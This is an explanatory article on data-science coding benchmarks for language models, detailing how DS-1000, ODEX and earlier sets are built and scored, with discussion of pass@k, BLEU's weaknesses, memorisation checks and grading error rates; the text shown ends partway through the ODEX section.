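# Data-science coding benchmarks for language models: DS-1000, ODEX, BigCodeBench, CIBench and how quickly they saturate

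## How a data-science coding benchmark works, and what existed before 2022

A data-science coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that measures how well a language model writes code for working with data, such as cleaning a table, computing a statistic, fitting a predictive model or drawing a plot. The code is nearly always Python, and most of it uses libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. NumPy provides arrays of numbers, pandas provides tables (called dataframes), scikit-learn provides machine-learning methods and Matplotlib provides plots. Every model gets the same tasks, and the same procedure scores the answers.

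DS-1000 and ODEX appeared in late 2022, BigCodeBench and CIBench in 2024. All four rely mainly on execution-based evaluation, which means running the generated code and checking the result instead of comparing its text with a reference answer. Models have improved a great deal since then, and there is now dispute over whether the best ones have already saturated these benchmarks and whether a high score predicts good analysis work at all.

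### From prompt to verdict

*JuICe* (Agashe, Iyer and Zettlemoyer, 2019) reproduces a classroom exercise that illustrates the parts of a benchmark problem. An array named `unemployment` holds the unemployment rate at the start of each quarter. The prompt is the request to find the biggest increase from one quarter to the next. The code context is the lines that import NumPy and load the array, which give the model the array's name. The model then writes the code that comes next. The reference solution, which is the benchmark's own correct code, is a single line, `max(np.diff(unemployment))`, where `np.diff` subtracts each value from the one after it.

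To check an answer by running it, someone has to write test cases. A test case consists of an input and a check that the generated code's output must pass. Here, the input could be the rates 5.0, 5.4, 5.1 and 6.0, and the check could be that the result equals 0.9.

The code then runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps a faulty or malicious program from damaging the host machine or reaching the network. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built one because the intent behind public programs is unknown and generated programs are often wrong. A data-science sandbox also holds every library at a fixed version, so that the same code gives the same result when it is run later.

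### Counting successes: pass@k

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two requests with the same prompt can bring back different code. How many tries should it get? Most researchers answer by reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a task passes all its tests. Chen and colleagues took the measure from earlier work on turning pseudocode into programs, in which researchers drew exactly k answers per task and counted the task as solved if any of them passed. Figures obtained that way can vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues therefore drew more answers than they needed, n of them (200 in their case), counted the c that passed, and computed

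pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible handfuls of k answers that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a task and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, because 7 of the 10 answers fail. For k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five answers, of which 21 contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating the five tries as independent draws with a 30% chance each gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

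The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one answer each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure applies to users who already have tests that can pick out a correct answer from the hundred, and few do. The best temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of words, also depends on k. For one mid-sized model, a low temperature worked best for pass@1 and a high one for pass@100, because variety helps only when one success among many answers is enough. Pass@k is still the standard measure. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses its simplest form, pass@1 from a single answer with the randomness switched off, which is the percentage of tasks solved.

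### Scoring by resemblance

Before 2022, researchers typically evaluated data-science code by comparing its text with that of a reference solution, usually using BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation. BLEU is computed by splitting both texts into tokens (names, numbers, brackets and other symbols) and finding the shares of the generated code's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty if the generated code is too short.

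BLEU can score wrong code above correct code, as the unemployment exercise shows. The reference solution, `max(np.diff(unemployment))`, has nine tokens. If a model writes `min(np.diff(unemployment))`, it finds the steepest fall instead of the biggest rise. Only the first token differs, so the four shares are 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, and BLEU is 0.86 out of 1. Another model might write `(unemployment[1:] - unemployment[:-1]).max()`, which subtracts each value from the next and takes the largest difference. This code is correct, but it shares no run of three tokens with the reference, so its plain BLEU score is zero.

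*Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to extract matching pairs of questions and code from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. That work led to CoNaLa, a challenge from Carnegie Mellon University with 2,379 training examples and 500 test examples, most of them very short, such as sorting a list in reverse order. On the CoNaLa site, the organisers acknowledge that the meaning of the output matters most and that unit tests would be one way to check it. But the snippets used so many libraries and environments that the organisers lacked the time and resources to write the tests, so they used BLEU as a proxy.

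JuICe, which Agashe and colleagues built from Jupyter notebooks, had the same problem on a larger scale. A notebook is a document that mixes cells of text with cells of code, and it is widely used for data analysis. The training set had 1.5 million code cells. The 3,725 cells for development and testing came from course assignments and in-class exercises, and a model had to produce each cell from the text and code above it. The best model reached a BLEU of about 21 out of 100 and matched the reference exactly in 5.7% of cases. Agashe and colleagues estimated that even students' own solutions would get a BLEU of 60 and match exactly only 23% of the time. When they checked 50 of the model's apparent errors, 15% were equivalent to the reference. They suggested that future evaluations run the code.

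Later measurements support the suspicion. Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for correct and incorrect Codex answers to four tasks and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), who introduced ODEX in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, also found almost no difference in BLEU between code that passed its tests and code that failed.

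### Small puzzles with tests

Execution-based evaluation of Python became established in 2021 with two benchmarks that had little to do with data science. HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, consists of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring, the short description beneath it. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) presented MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 tasks. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote a problem statement (typically one sentence), a solution and three tests for each task. Half of the solutions are five lines or fewer.

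The problems in HumanEval and MBPP are puzzles about numbers, lists and strings. Wang and colleagues found that 94.5% of HumanEval problems and 81.5% of MBPP problems used no libraries, not even Python's standard library. A model could therefore do very well on both benchmarks, as models soon did, without ever working with a table of data.

The two benchmarks also showed that wrong code can pass its tests. One MBPP task is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every answer that Austin and colleagues sampled from their best model removed *all* occurrences, and every one passed, because no test string contained the character more than twice. They wrote harsher tests for 50 problems and estimated that about 12% of apparent solutions were wrong. HumanEval had the same weakness. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports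 that pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% after many more tests were added to HumanEval. Still, weak tests can be fixed by adding better ones, and BLEU has no comparable fix.

### DSP and ExeDS: the first data-science code that ran

In *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant*, Chandel, Clement and colleagues (2022) avoided the work of writing tests by using ones that teachers had already written. Many instructors mark notebook assignments with a tool called nbgrader, which runs a cell of assertions (statements that raise an error if a condition is false) after each student solution. The team started with 33,000 such notebooks and tried to run them all in a standard installation of Python 3.9. They threw out any notebook that had lost its data files, needed an unusual library or took more than ten minutes to run a cell, which left 2,134. Most of these had no assertion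 that referred to what the student was supposed to write. The final set, called Data Science Problems (DSP), contains 306 notebooks with 1,119 problems and 92 data files.

The benchmark contains less data science than its name suggests. In a sample of 50 problems that Chandel and colleagues sorted by hand, 39.5% were mathematics, 26% were general programming, 20% involved tables and 12.5% were machine learning. Only 395 of the 1,119 problems are in notebooks that use a data file. Their own model, JuPyT5, solved 77.5% of the problems, but it had 100 attempts at each and its input included the cell after the gap, which contains the tests. Including that cell doubled the model's performance.

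*Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExeDS, a benchmark of 534 problems, all from notebooks that use pandas. It checks code by its printed output instead of with tests. The team took the JuICe notebooks, downloaded the missing data from GitHub, ran the notebooks and kept each cell's printed output as the right answer. A model's code is correct if it prints the same output, with numbers compared to two decimal places. The team left out cells that drew figures and cells longer than five lines, and two students wrote new descriptions of the rest.

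ExeDS provided the clearest evidence against BLEU, because Huang and colleagues scored the same answers by both text overlap and execution. CodeGPT, which they had trained further on notebooks, had a BLEU of 26.4 and printed the correct output 12.7% of the time. Codex, with no such training, had a BLEU of 3.9 and was correct 27.7% of the time. Codex ranked second of the eight models by execution, despite being among the worst by BLEU. Presumably CodeGPT had learned to imitate how people write notebooks, which raised its BLEU score.

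Matching output is still a crude check. Of 50 wrong outputs the team examined, 8% came from code that computed the right result but never printed it, and another 24% came from code that printed too much. Incorrect code can also pass, because the benchmark runs each answer on only one set of data and the code may happen to be right for that data.

### Why data-science code is hard to test

Tests for data-science problems take more work to write than tests for general ones, which gave DSP a reason to borrow its tests and ExeDS a reason to avoid them. A HumanEval test needs a number or a short list as its input, while a data-science test may need a table with suitable columns, a matrix or a trained classifier, which somebody has to construct. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DS-1000*, give this as the reason data-science benchmarks have fewer tests per problem than general ones.

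Checking the output is even harder. In the unemployment example the expected result was 0.9, but a computer that subtracts 5.1 from 6.0 gets 0.9000000000000004, so a test for strict equality would fail even the reference solution. The test needs a tolerance, and someone must decide how wide to make it. Wang and colleagues point out that a test causes an error when it compares two NumPy arrays with the ordinary equality operator, so arrays need a separate comparison function.

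Some tasks have random answers. If the user asks for random whole numbers from 3 to 5, the test can only check that the results are whole numbers in that range. For a large sample from a given probability distribution, checking the range is not enough, so Lai and colleagues use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which judges whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Other tasks have many valid answers because the request leaves choices open, such as the colours of a plot or the settings of a learning algorithm. Two plots may differ in every pixel and both be what the user wanted, so a tester has to check the plot object for the features the user requested, such as grid lines.

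The libraries also change. Lai and colleagues mention `tf.math.reciprocal`, a function that works only in newer versions of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Whether an answer that uses it is right depends on which version the evaluator has installed, and a model trained on old code can fail on a new installation even when its approach to the problem is correct. Fixing the versions makes scores comparable over time, but the benchmark gradually becomes a test of outdated libraries.

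### One reply or many, and answers seen before

All six of these early benchmarks consist of single-turn tasks, in which the model answers in one reply and cannot run its code and correct it. This holds even for the notebook benchmarks, which look like longer sessions. When JuPyT5 worked on the fourth problem in a DSP notebook, Chandel and colleagues supplied the correct solutions to the first three, so that an early mistake would not spoil the later answers. In a multi-turn task, the model runs code, sees the output and continues over several steps, building on its own earlier work, including any mistakes.

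Analysts write and revise code in several steps, and early evidence suggested that a single reply understates what a model can do. When Austin and colleagues let people comment on a model's code in plain English, the share of problems solved rose from 30% to 65% over four turns. An agent, which is a language model that runs code and reads files in a loop until it submits an answer, has to find its own errors without such comments. *Measuring Data Science Automation*, a survey of data-science evaluations by Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), found that most test either an assistant that follows fixed instructions or a fully autonomous agent, with little in between.

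The remaining worry is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid this, because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from a single programming-contest site. Chandel and colleagues kept the repositories behind DSP out of JuPyT5's training data. Austin and colleagues searched their training data for lines from the MBPP solutions and found more than half the lines for only 32 of the 974 problems, though a search for identical lines will miss a solution with renamed variables. All three teams could take these precautions because they had trained the models themselves. Someone who tests another company's model usually cannot inspect its training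 data. The difficulty is greatest for tasks from Stack Overflow, the source of the DS-1000 problems, because the accepted answer appears directly below the question.

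## DS-1000: a thousand problems from Stack Overflow

Lai and colleagues used Stack Overflow despite this risk because its users ask about real work. A post there often includes the asker's own failed code, an error message, or a small table next to the desired result. Earlier benchmarks had little of this context. DS-1000 problems average 140 words, against 23 for HumanEval and 14 for CoNaLa. Lai and colleagues blamed a streetlight effect, in which researchers measured models on contest and interview puzzles because these came with ready-made tests, whether or not anyone needed the programs. Five members of the team, all computer science students who knew data science, spent about 1,200 hours building DS-1000, from picking the posts to the final review.

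### From 4,500 posts to 451

The team collected posts by library and kept those with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. More than 26,000 posts about pandas met this standard, but fewer than 2,000 posts about PyTorch, a library for neural networks, did. Old posts have had longer to gather votes, so for pandas and TensorFlow the required votes and views also depended on the year. A pandas post from 2012 needed 50 votes and 5,000 views, while one from 2022 needed one vote and 1,000 views.

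The team drew 4,500 of the remaining posts at random: 1,000 each for NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, 500 each for scikit-learn and SciPy (a library for scientific computing), and 250 each for TensorFlow and PyTorch. Annotators then scored every post, favouring problems that were clearly described, useful in practice, testable, likely to be difficult for models, and accompanied by an example of input and output. The 451 top-ranked posts became the basis of DS-1000.

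More than half of the posts were excluded because the user wanted an explanation instead of code. Others had no testable answer, such as a request for tips on training a large network on a graphics card with too little memory, or a question from a user who could not get scikit-learn to load after installing it. DS-1000 therefore covers only questions that can be answered with a short, checkable piece of code. The annotators also preferred posts that looked hard for models, so a score of 40% does not mean that a model could answer 40% of the data-science questions on Stack Overflow.

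### One problem, from post to verdict

One of the 451 posts concerns a table with two columns, A (1, 2, 3) and B (4, 5, 6). The user wants to add columns named `inv_A` and `inv_B` that contain the inverse of each value, meaning 1 divided by that value. The user shows the expected table and mentions that a loop would work, but that there should be a neater way.

The annotators had to turn this into something a computer could run. They wrote a code context that imports pandas and builds the table under the name `df`. The context also tells the model to put its answer in a variable called `result`, because otherwise a correct program that named its table `output` would fail. A correct answer is

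`result = df.join((1 / df).add_prefix("inv_"))`

which divides 1 by the whole table at once, renames the new columns and attaches them to the old ones. A model could also go through the table cell by cell:

```
result = df.copy()
for column in df.columns:
    for row in df.index:
        result.loc[row, "inv_" + column] = 1 / df.loc[row, column]
```

This code gives the same table, so it passes the test cases. But it would be far slower than the one-line version on a table with a million rows, and the user asked for something better than a loop. DS-1000 rejects it because the grading program for this problem also searches the code for loops. This rule is an example of a surface-form constraint, which requires the code to use or avoid a given function or keyword.

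The rule rejects more code than its purpose requires. A loop over only the columns, which handles each column in one step, would be almost as fast as the one-line version on this table, but it would also fail.

Constraints of this kind apply to 19.4% of the problems. They are most common for NumPy (36.4%), where the goal is often to replace a loop with a single operation on the whole array, and Matplotlib problems have none. In a SciPy example, a user had set the diagonal of a sparse matrix to zero. Sparse matrices save memory by storing only nonzero entries, but the user found that the new zeros still took up storage. An ordinary equality check cannot detect this, since a stored zero equals a missing one, so the test also counts the stored entries. The user did not want to convert the matrix to an ordinary one and back, so the constraint rejects the functions that do so. This is a much narrower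 form of text comparison than BLEU, because a constraint covers one detail that matters to the user and leaves the model free to write the rest in any way.

Most test cases started from the example in the post, and the annotators added others by hand, for an average of only 1.6 per problem. According to the project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DS-1000 Data Science Code Generation*, the test program replaces the example input with its own, runs the reference solution and the model's code on it, and compares the results. An answer that copies the expected table from the post should therefore fail if at least one test uses different numbers.

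The reference solutions average 3.6 lines. They came from highly voted answers on Stack Overflow, which were not always right. In one pandas post, the user wanted the names of all columns that contain a certain word but do not match it exactly. The top-voted answer ignored the second condition. Lai and colleagues corrected the solution and added a test for that condition.

Matplotlib problems had to be rewritten because users often explain what they want with a picture, and the models of 2022 could not process them. The annotators replaced each picture with a short instruction, for example to plot y over x with blue dashed grid lines. These problems average 21 words and have one test each. The test accepts any image that matches the reference exactly. If the images differ, it checks the plot object for the requested features.

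### The numpy-100 experiment

Lai and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out whether a model could pass such problems from memory. They used numpy-100, a list of 100 NumPy exercises with solutions, which GitHub users had copied more than 4,700 times. One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in an array of shape (6, 7, 8). The published solution is `np.unravel_index(99, (6,7,8))`, which uses 99 because Python counts from zero.

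The team chose 20 of the exercises, wrote a code context and one test for each, and sampled ten answers per exercise from Codex-002, the best public code model at the time. Codex-002 got 72.5% right. When the team reworded the questions ("I have an array with shape (6,7,8)") or altered the surrounding code in ways that kept the same solution correct, its score fell to 50.8%. When they changed what the questions asked for without making them harder for a person, for example by asking for the 99th element instead of the 100th, its score fell to 23.6%, and in 36% of these cases the model still gave the answer to the original question.

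Memorisation would produce this pattern. A model that recalls an answer can still get a reworded exercise right if it recognises it, but the recalled answer is wrong once the question has changed. With only twenty exercises, the standard error of a score like 72.5% could be as large as ten points, but that is too little to explain a fall of 49 points.

Memorization may not be the only cause, however, because rewording alone can lower a score. *NLPerturbator* (2024) tested six code models and found cases in which a model passed with the original prompt and failed with a reworded one. The size of the loss varied between models and kinds of change. The 36% figure is also ambiguous, because an ordinary mistake can look the same as a recalled answer. In the array exercise, the old answer contains the number 99, which a programmer would also write for the 99th element after forgetting that Python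 counts from zero.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which researchers altered 20 mathematics questions that their model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell somewhat after the larger alterations, but the researchers did not take this as clear evidence of memorisation because they found it hard to keep the difficulty constant. The drop on numpy-100 was much steeper, and the exercises had thousands of copies online, so memorisation is probably the main explanation there.

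### Changing the questions

Lai and colleagues then made the same two kinds of change, which they call perturbations, to the DS-1000 problems. A surface perturbation leaves the reference solution unchanged, while a semantic perturbation changes it but is meant to keep the difficulty the same. For instance, the semantic version of the problem about inverse columns requires exponentials instead of inverses. Other semantic versions reverse the order of a list or require a different type of result. Even changing a minimum to a maximum took a lot of work, because an annotator had to find every "smallest" and "minimum" in the text and then revise the code context, the solution and the tests.

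The team also wrote difficult rewrites, which are meant to be harder for people as well. In one original post, a classifier gives each item a probability for each of three classes, and the user wants a column of the most probable class for each item. In the rewrite, the user wants a row of the least probable class for each item. In another rewrite, the model must run a statistical test and also decide from the result whether to reject the hypothesis.

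| Library | Original | Surface | Semantic | Difficult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 100 | 24 | 88 | 79 | 291 |
| NumPy | 97 | 22 | 51 | 50 | 220 |
| Matplotlib | 111 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 155 |
| scikit-learn | 46 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 115 |
| SciPy | 58 | 11 | 20 | 17 | 106 |
| PyTorch | 22 | 27 | 11 | 8 | 68 |
| TensorFlow | 17 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 45 |
| All | 451 | 152 | 235 | 162 | 1,000 |

Lai and colleagues state in their abstract that models cannot answer the problems correctly by memorising solutions. Later researchers have relied on this claim, and *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code* (2025), for example, repeats it when introducing DS-1000 as its test set. But the counts in the table support only a weaker claim. The 451 original problems are unperturbed and the 152 surface versions keep the original solution, so for 603 of the 1,000 problems the Stack Overflow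 solution is still essentially right once the variable names are changed to fit. The other 397 need a different solution.

The originals also matter when a model can search the web. *CoCoST* (2024) presents a method in which a model searches online before it writes code, and more than half of the websites in its search results were from Stack Overflow. The researchers therefore blocked every question used as a source for DS-1000. This suggests that the original answers can still help with the perturbed problems.

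Perturbed versions of the same problem are also not statistically independent. The thousand problems come from only 451 posts, and a model that solves one version will probably solve the others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026) lists DS-1000 among the benchmarks with clustered questions, for which the true margin of error is wider than the usual formula gives.

### How often the grading is wrong

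With so few tests per problem, wrong answers might easily pass. At least three annotators reviewed each problem and its tests. They also checked that the tests rejected programs known to be wrong, such as the solution to a different version of the same problem.

Lai and colleagues then measured the errors that remained. They took ten problems from each library, drew 40 answers to each from Codex-002, and compared the automatic verdict on all 2,800 answers with their own judgement. They found that 1.8% of the accepted answers were wrong and 0.5% of the rejected answers were right. Four of the 70 problems (5.7%) had at least one wrong answer accepted, and four had at least one right answer rejected. For a rough comparison, the team cites an earlier finding, made with a different model and method, that 60% of problems in APPS, a collection of contest problems with about 13 tests each, had a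 wrong answer accepted.

These are good results, but the 1.8% and 0.5% rates both depend on how many answers the model gets right. Suppose the tests accepted 40% of the 2,800 answers, which is close to Codex-002's score on the whole benchmark. The audit would then have found about 20 wrong answers among the 1,120 accepted and about 8 right answers among the 1,680 rejected. The tests would therefore have accepted about 1.2% of all wrong answers and rejected about 0.7% of all right ones.

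For a strong model, wrongly rejected answers become a larger problem than wrongly accepted ones. If a much stronger model gets 90% of the answers right and the tests' error rates stay the same, only 280 answers are wrong and about three of those pass, so the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones drops to about 0.1%. But about 18 of the 2,520 right answers fail, and they make up about 6% of the rejected answers, up from 0.5%.

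The tests may also misgrade answers from newer models at a different rate. A better model tends to make subtler errors, which one or two tests are less likely to catch, or it may solve a problem correctly in a way the annotators didn't anticipate. The audit covered only Codex-002, so measuring how often this happens would require repeating the manual check on answers from current models.

*Eval-Arena*, a project that compares many models' results question by question, provides some indirect evidence about faulty problems in DS-1000. It found that no model had solved 11.2% of the problems, some of which may be faulty and others merely hard. On 1.2% of the problems, weaker models tended to do better than stronger ones, which is a sign of a faulty question or test. DS-1000 does well on this measure, since HumanEval also had 1.2% of such problems and MBPP had 4%.

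Other errors arise before the tests run, when a program extracts the code from the model's reply. In February 2026 the maintainers of the UK government's version of DS-1000 improved this step, noting that fewer correct answers would be marked wrong. According to Ecosyste.ms, an answer that fails to import part of a library can also pass if an earlier answer in the same process has already imported it, and the benchmark's maintainers advise running each problem separately.

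### Two ways to ask the same question

Lai and colleagues offered each problem in two prompt formats. In the insertion format, the prompt contains the code before and after a gap, and the model fills in the gap. For the inverse-columns problem, the line after the gap is `print(result)`, which shows what to name the answer. In the completion format, the prompt contains only what comes before the gap, including a comment with the instruction to put the solution in `result`. For some problems, the completion prompt also has to describe in words what the later code does, such as using a trained classifier to predict probabilities.

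DS-1000 uses insertion as its official format, partly because programmers often add code in the middle of a file. But many models could only write from left to right and needed the completion format. Matplotlib problems exist only as completions, since the test can find the current plot without needing its name.

Codex-002 scored 39.2% with completion and 43.3% with insertion. Lai and colleagues suggested that models able to fill gaps make better use of the code that follows them. Their other test, on InCoder, a smaller model trained specifically to fill gaps, gives this idea little support. InCoder scored 7.4% with completion and 7.5% with insertion, though a model that fails nearly every problem may be too weak to show a difference.

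Later papers did not all use the same format. *Magicoder* (2023) reports only completion scores because its base model cannot fill gaps. *WizardCoder* (2023) also reports insertion scores, which required using the special gap symbol of StarCoder, an open code model. *CoCoST* treats the two formats as nearly equivalent and uses completion, but a four-point difference between formats is as large as many of the differences between competing models.

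In April 2024 the maintainers released a simplified version of DS-1000 without insertion. According to Ecosyste.ms, they reasoned that the code after the gap only specified the form of the output, and that current models could follow a simple instruction instead. They also moved from Python 3.7 to 3.10 with newer libraries, and found that this made little difference to the scores. Codex-002 scored 38.8% on the new version, close to its old completion score. This 38.8% is the right baseline for later results, rather than the better-known 43.3%. Eval Arena's *DS1000*, for example, lists 59.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024).

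Dropping insertion did not fully remove the effect of format. On the same leaderboard, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open Chinese model, scores 46.7%, while the version trained to follow instructions scores 23.3%. The instruction-trained version probably often replied in a form that the grading program did not expect, for example by repeating the code context or adding explanations, since the training is unlikely to have destroyed half of the model's knowledge of pandas and NumPy.

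### The first scores

Lai and colleagues tested five models in late 2022, with 40 answers to each problem. InCoder scored lowest, at 7.4%, and Codex-002 scored highest, at 43.3%. With the completion format, CodeGen scored 8.4%, a small Codex model called Cushman scored 18.1%, and the older Codex-001 scored 20.2%. The two weakest models often wrote comments instead of the requested code.

Codex-002 did much better with some libraries than with others:

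| Library | Completion (%) | Insertion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| pandas | 26.5 | 30.1 |
| SciPy | 31.8 | 34.8 |
| TensorFlow | 39.3 | 53.4 |
| PyTorch | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| NumPy | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| scikit-learn | 44.8 | 53.7 |
| Matplotlib | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| All problems | 39.2 | 43.3 |

Pandas, the library most closely tied to everyday work with tables, was the hardest. Its reference solutions are the longest, at 5.4 lines on average, and more than a quarter of its problems are difficult rewrites. Pandas also lowers the overall score because it accounts for 291 of the 1,000 problems. If all seven libraries counted equally, Codex-002 would have scored about 46% with insertion. The high Matplotlib score is probably due in part to the short, explicit instructions that the annotators wrote.

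One of Codex-002's failures shows what made the problems hard. A user wanted to remove the zeros from an array, along with any value that repeated the one before it, so that 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 would become 1, 2, 1, 3. The user explained that `np.unique` wouldn't work because it would remove every duplicate and keep the zero. Codex-002 used `np.unique` anyway, while the reference solution needs several steps.

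Lai and colleagues also compared the perturbed problems with their originals, leaving out Matplotlib. Codex-002's score fell from 53.2% to 49.8% after surface perturbations and from 47.2% to 38.2% after semantic ones. Both drops are far smaller than on numpy-100. The team concluded that Codex-002 may have memorised some of the Stack Overflow solutions, but fewer than for numpy-100, because they appear less often on the web. The results for single libraries are erratic. After semantic perturbations, the score fell by 34.6 points on PyTorch, which has only 11 such problems, and by 3.6 points on pandas, which has 88. On scikit-learn, the score rose by 3.1 points after surface perturbations. A few perturbed problems that happened to be harder than their originals could account for part of the average drop.

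The difficult rewrites had a much larger effect. Codex-002 solved 46.8% of the original versions of these problems but only 21.0% of the rewrites. The team deliberately made these 162 problems harder than the users' original questions to challenge future models, which accounts for part of the gap between 43.3% and a perfect score.

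## ODEX and BigCodeBench: testing many libraries instead of seven

A script for data analysis rarely stays within the seven libraries of DS-1000. It may download a file, unpack it, convert the dates and search the text for postcodes before it builds a table, and each step can use a different library. With only about a thousand problems, a benchmark that covers more libraries has fewer problems on each. DS-1000 has many problems on each of a few libraries, while ODEX and BigCodeBench spread a similar number of problems over 79 and 139 libraries.

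Wang and colleagues published ODEX (Open-Domain Execution) in December 2022. It has 945 problems and 1,707 test cases. Of the problems, 505 (53.4%) are open-domain, meaning that the solution needs at least one library, either included with Python or installed separately. The other 440 are closed-domain and need only the core language, so the benchmark can measure how much worse a model does when a problem requires libraries.

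The 79 libraries in ODEX appear very unevenly. Pandas occurs 81 times and NumPy 80 times, followed by `re` (text search) with 62 and `os` (files and folders) with 42, while thirty libraries occur only once. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted the Python files on GitHub that used each library, with a few very common libraries and many rare ones. Most of ODEX is not data science in the DS-1000 sense, since at most 21% of its problems use a DS-1000 library. PyTorch does not occur at all, and the counts for the other six add up to 197.

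### Turning snippets into testable functions

ODEX takes its questions and solutions from CoNaLa and a multilingual follow-up, MCoNaLa, which draw on Stack Overflow forums in four languages. It has 439 questions in English, 90 in Spanish, 164 in Japanese and 252 in Russian. The questions are short, averaging about 14 words in English. CoNaLa had no tests, so writing them was the main task. Wang and colleagues hired four undergraduates from 20 applicants, based on a trial with five problems. The annotators used translation tools for questions in languages they could not read.

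The work had four steps. Take the snippet `x = np.zeros(5)`, which creates an array of five zeros. It cannot run as it stands, because nothing has loaded NumPy, and it returns nothing that a test could check. The first step is to wrap the snippet in a function with inputs and outputs, and the second is to add the import lines it needs. The result looks roughly like this:

```
import numpy as np

def f():
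    """Create an array of five zeros."""
    return np.zeros(5)
```

The model receives everything except the last line, which it has to write. In the third step, the annotator writes test cases, each with an input, an expected output and an assertion that compares the expected output with the actual one. In the fourth step, the annotator runs the reference solution on every new test, and a test counts only if the solution passes it. In the final version, every reference solution passes all its tests.

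Because ODEX includes the import lines in the prompt, it measures whether a model can use a given library. It doesn't test whether the model can choose a suitable library, which is often the harder part for a person new to a field.

### Web requests, random numbers and equality

Covering many libraries brought in code that is difficult to test. Some solutions send a request to a website, so their results would depend on whether the site was running. The annotators replaced the sending function with a mock that always returns the status code 200, which means success, so the test can run without a network connection. But a mock replaces only the functions its author chose to replace, so an answer that sends the same request through a different library may bypass it and fail.

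For random output, the tests check only a range, so a program that always returned 4 would pass the test for random whole numbers from 3 to 5. Objects such as NumPy arrays need their library's own comparison function, in this case `np.array_equal`. A team working with seven libraries can work out such rules once and reuse them many times, but with 79 libraries, an annotator may have to learn how a library compares its objects for just one problem. This may be one reason ODEX has only 1.8 tests per problem.

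### The open-domain gap

Wang and colleagues tested three Codex models and several sizes of CodeGen, a family of smaller open models. The best model, Codex-002, solved 47.15% of the English problems with one answer (pass@1) and 73.12% with ten. Wang and colleagues sampled all answers at a temperature of 0.8, which is rather high for pass@1, so the pass@1 scores may be slightly too low.

| Language | Problems | Open-domain share (%) | Codex-002, pass@1 (%) | CodeGen 6.1B, pass@1 (%) |
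|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 439 | 52 | 47.15 | 34.49 |
| Spanish | 90 | 53 | 47.44 | 28.56 |
| Japanese | 164 | 69 | 41.46 | 35.55 |
| Russian | 252 | 45 | 51.87 | 44.64 |

The four language sets contain different questions, not translations of the same ones, so the table is not a ranking of how well Codex handles each language. Codex-002 did best on the Russian set, which has the fewest problems that need a library, and worst on the Japanese set, which has the most.

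Within each language, every Codex model did worse on open-domain problems than on closed-domain ones. The gap ranged from 4.34 points in Spanish to 38.57 points in Japanese. The Japanese gap widened with each new Codex model, so the 38.57-point gap is presumably from Codex-002. Its overall Japanese score of 41.46% would then reflect about 68% on closed-domain problems and 29% on open-domain ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 51 closed-domain problems in Japanese. The Spanish gap could be due to chance, because with 48 open and 42 closed problems its standard error could be as large as ten points.

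Better models did not reliably narrow the gap. From one Codex model to the next, it shrank slightly in Spanish but kept growing in English and Japanese, and Codex-002 had both the best scores and the widest gaps. Wang and colleagues concluded that the usual ways of improving a model may not be enough for open-domain code.

They were more hopeful about CodeGen, whose gaps were on average 6.0 points smaller than those of Codex. When CodeGen grew from 2.7 to 6.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the gap narrowed by about 6.3 points in English and 1.7 in Spanish. Most of the English narrowing came from the larger model getting worse at plain Python. Its overall English score fell slightly, from 35.24% to 34.49%, which together with the narrower gap implies that it gained about two points on open-domain problems and lost about four on closed-domain ones.

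Open-domain problems are probably harder in part because of the libraries, since a model has to produce the exact names and arguments of functions that may appear only a few times in its training data. But the open-domain and closed-domain problems were not matched for difficulty, and a plotting problem may require more than reversing a list. How common a library is also explains little. Codex-002 solved about half of the problems that used `random` or `math`, but its score could fall below 10% for the widely used Matplotlib and TensorFlow.

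The Matplotlib result is surprising because the same model scored highest on Matplotlib in DS-1000, at 57%. But the plotting questions in DS-1000 had been rewritten to be explicit, while the 22 Matplotlib problems in ODEX stayed close to what users had asked. A score for one library evidently depends as much on how the questions are worded as on how well the model knows the library.

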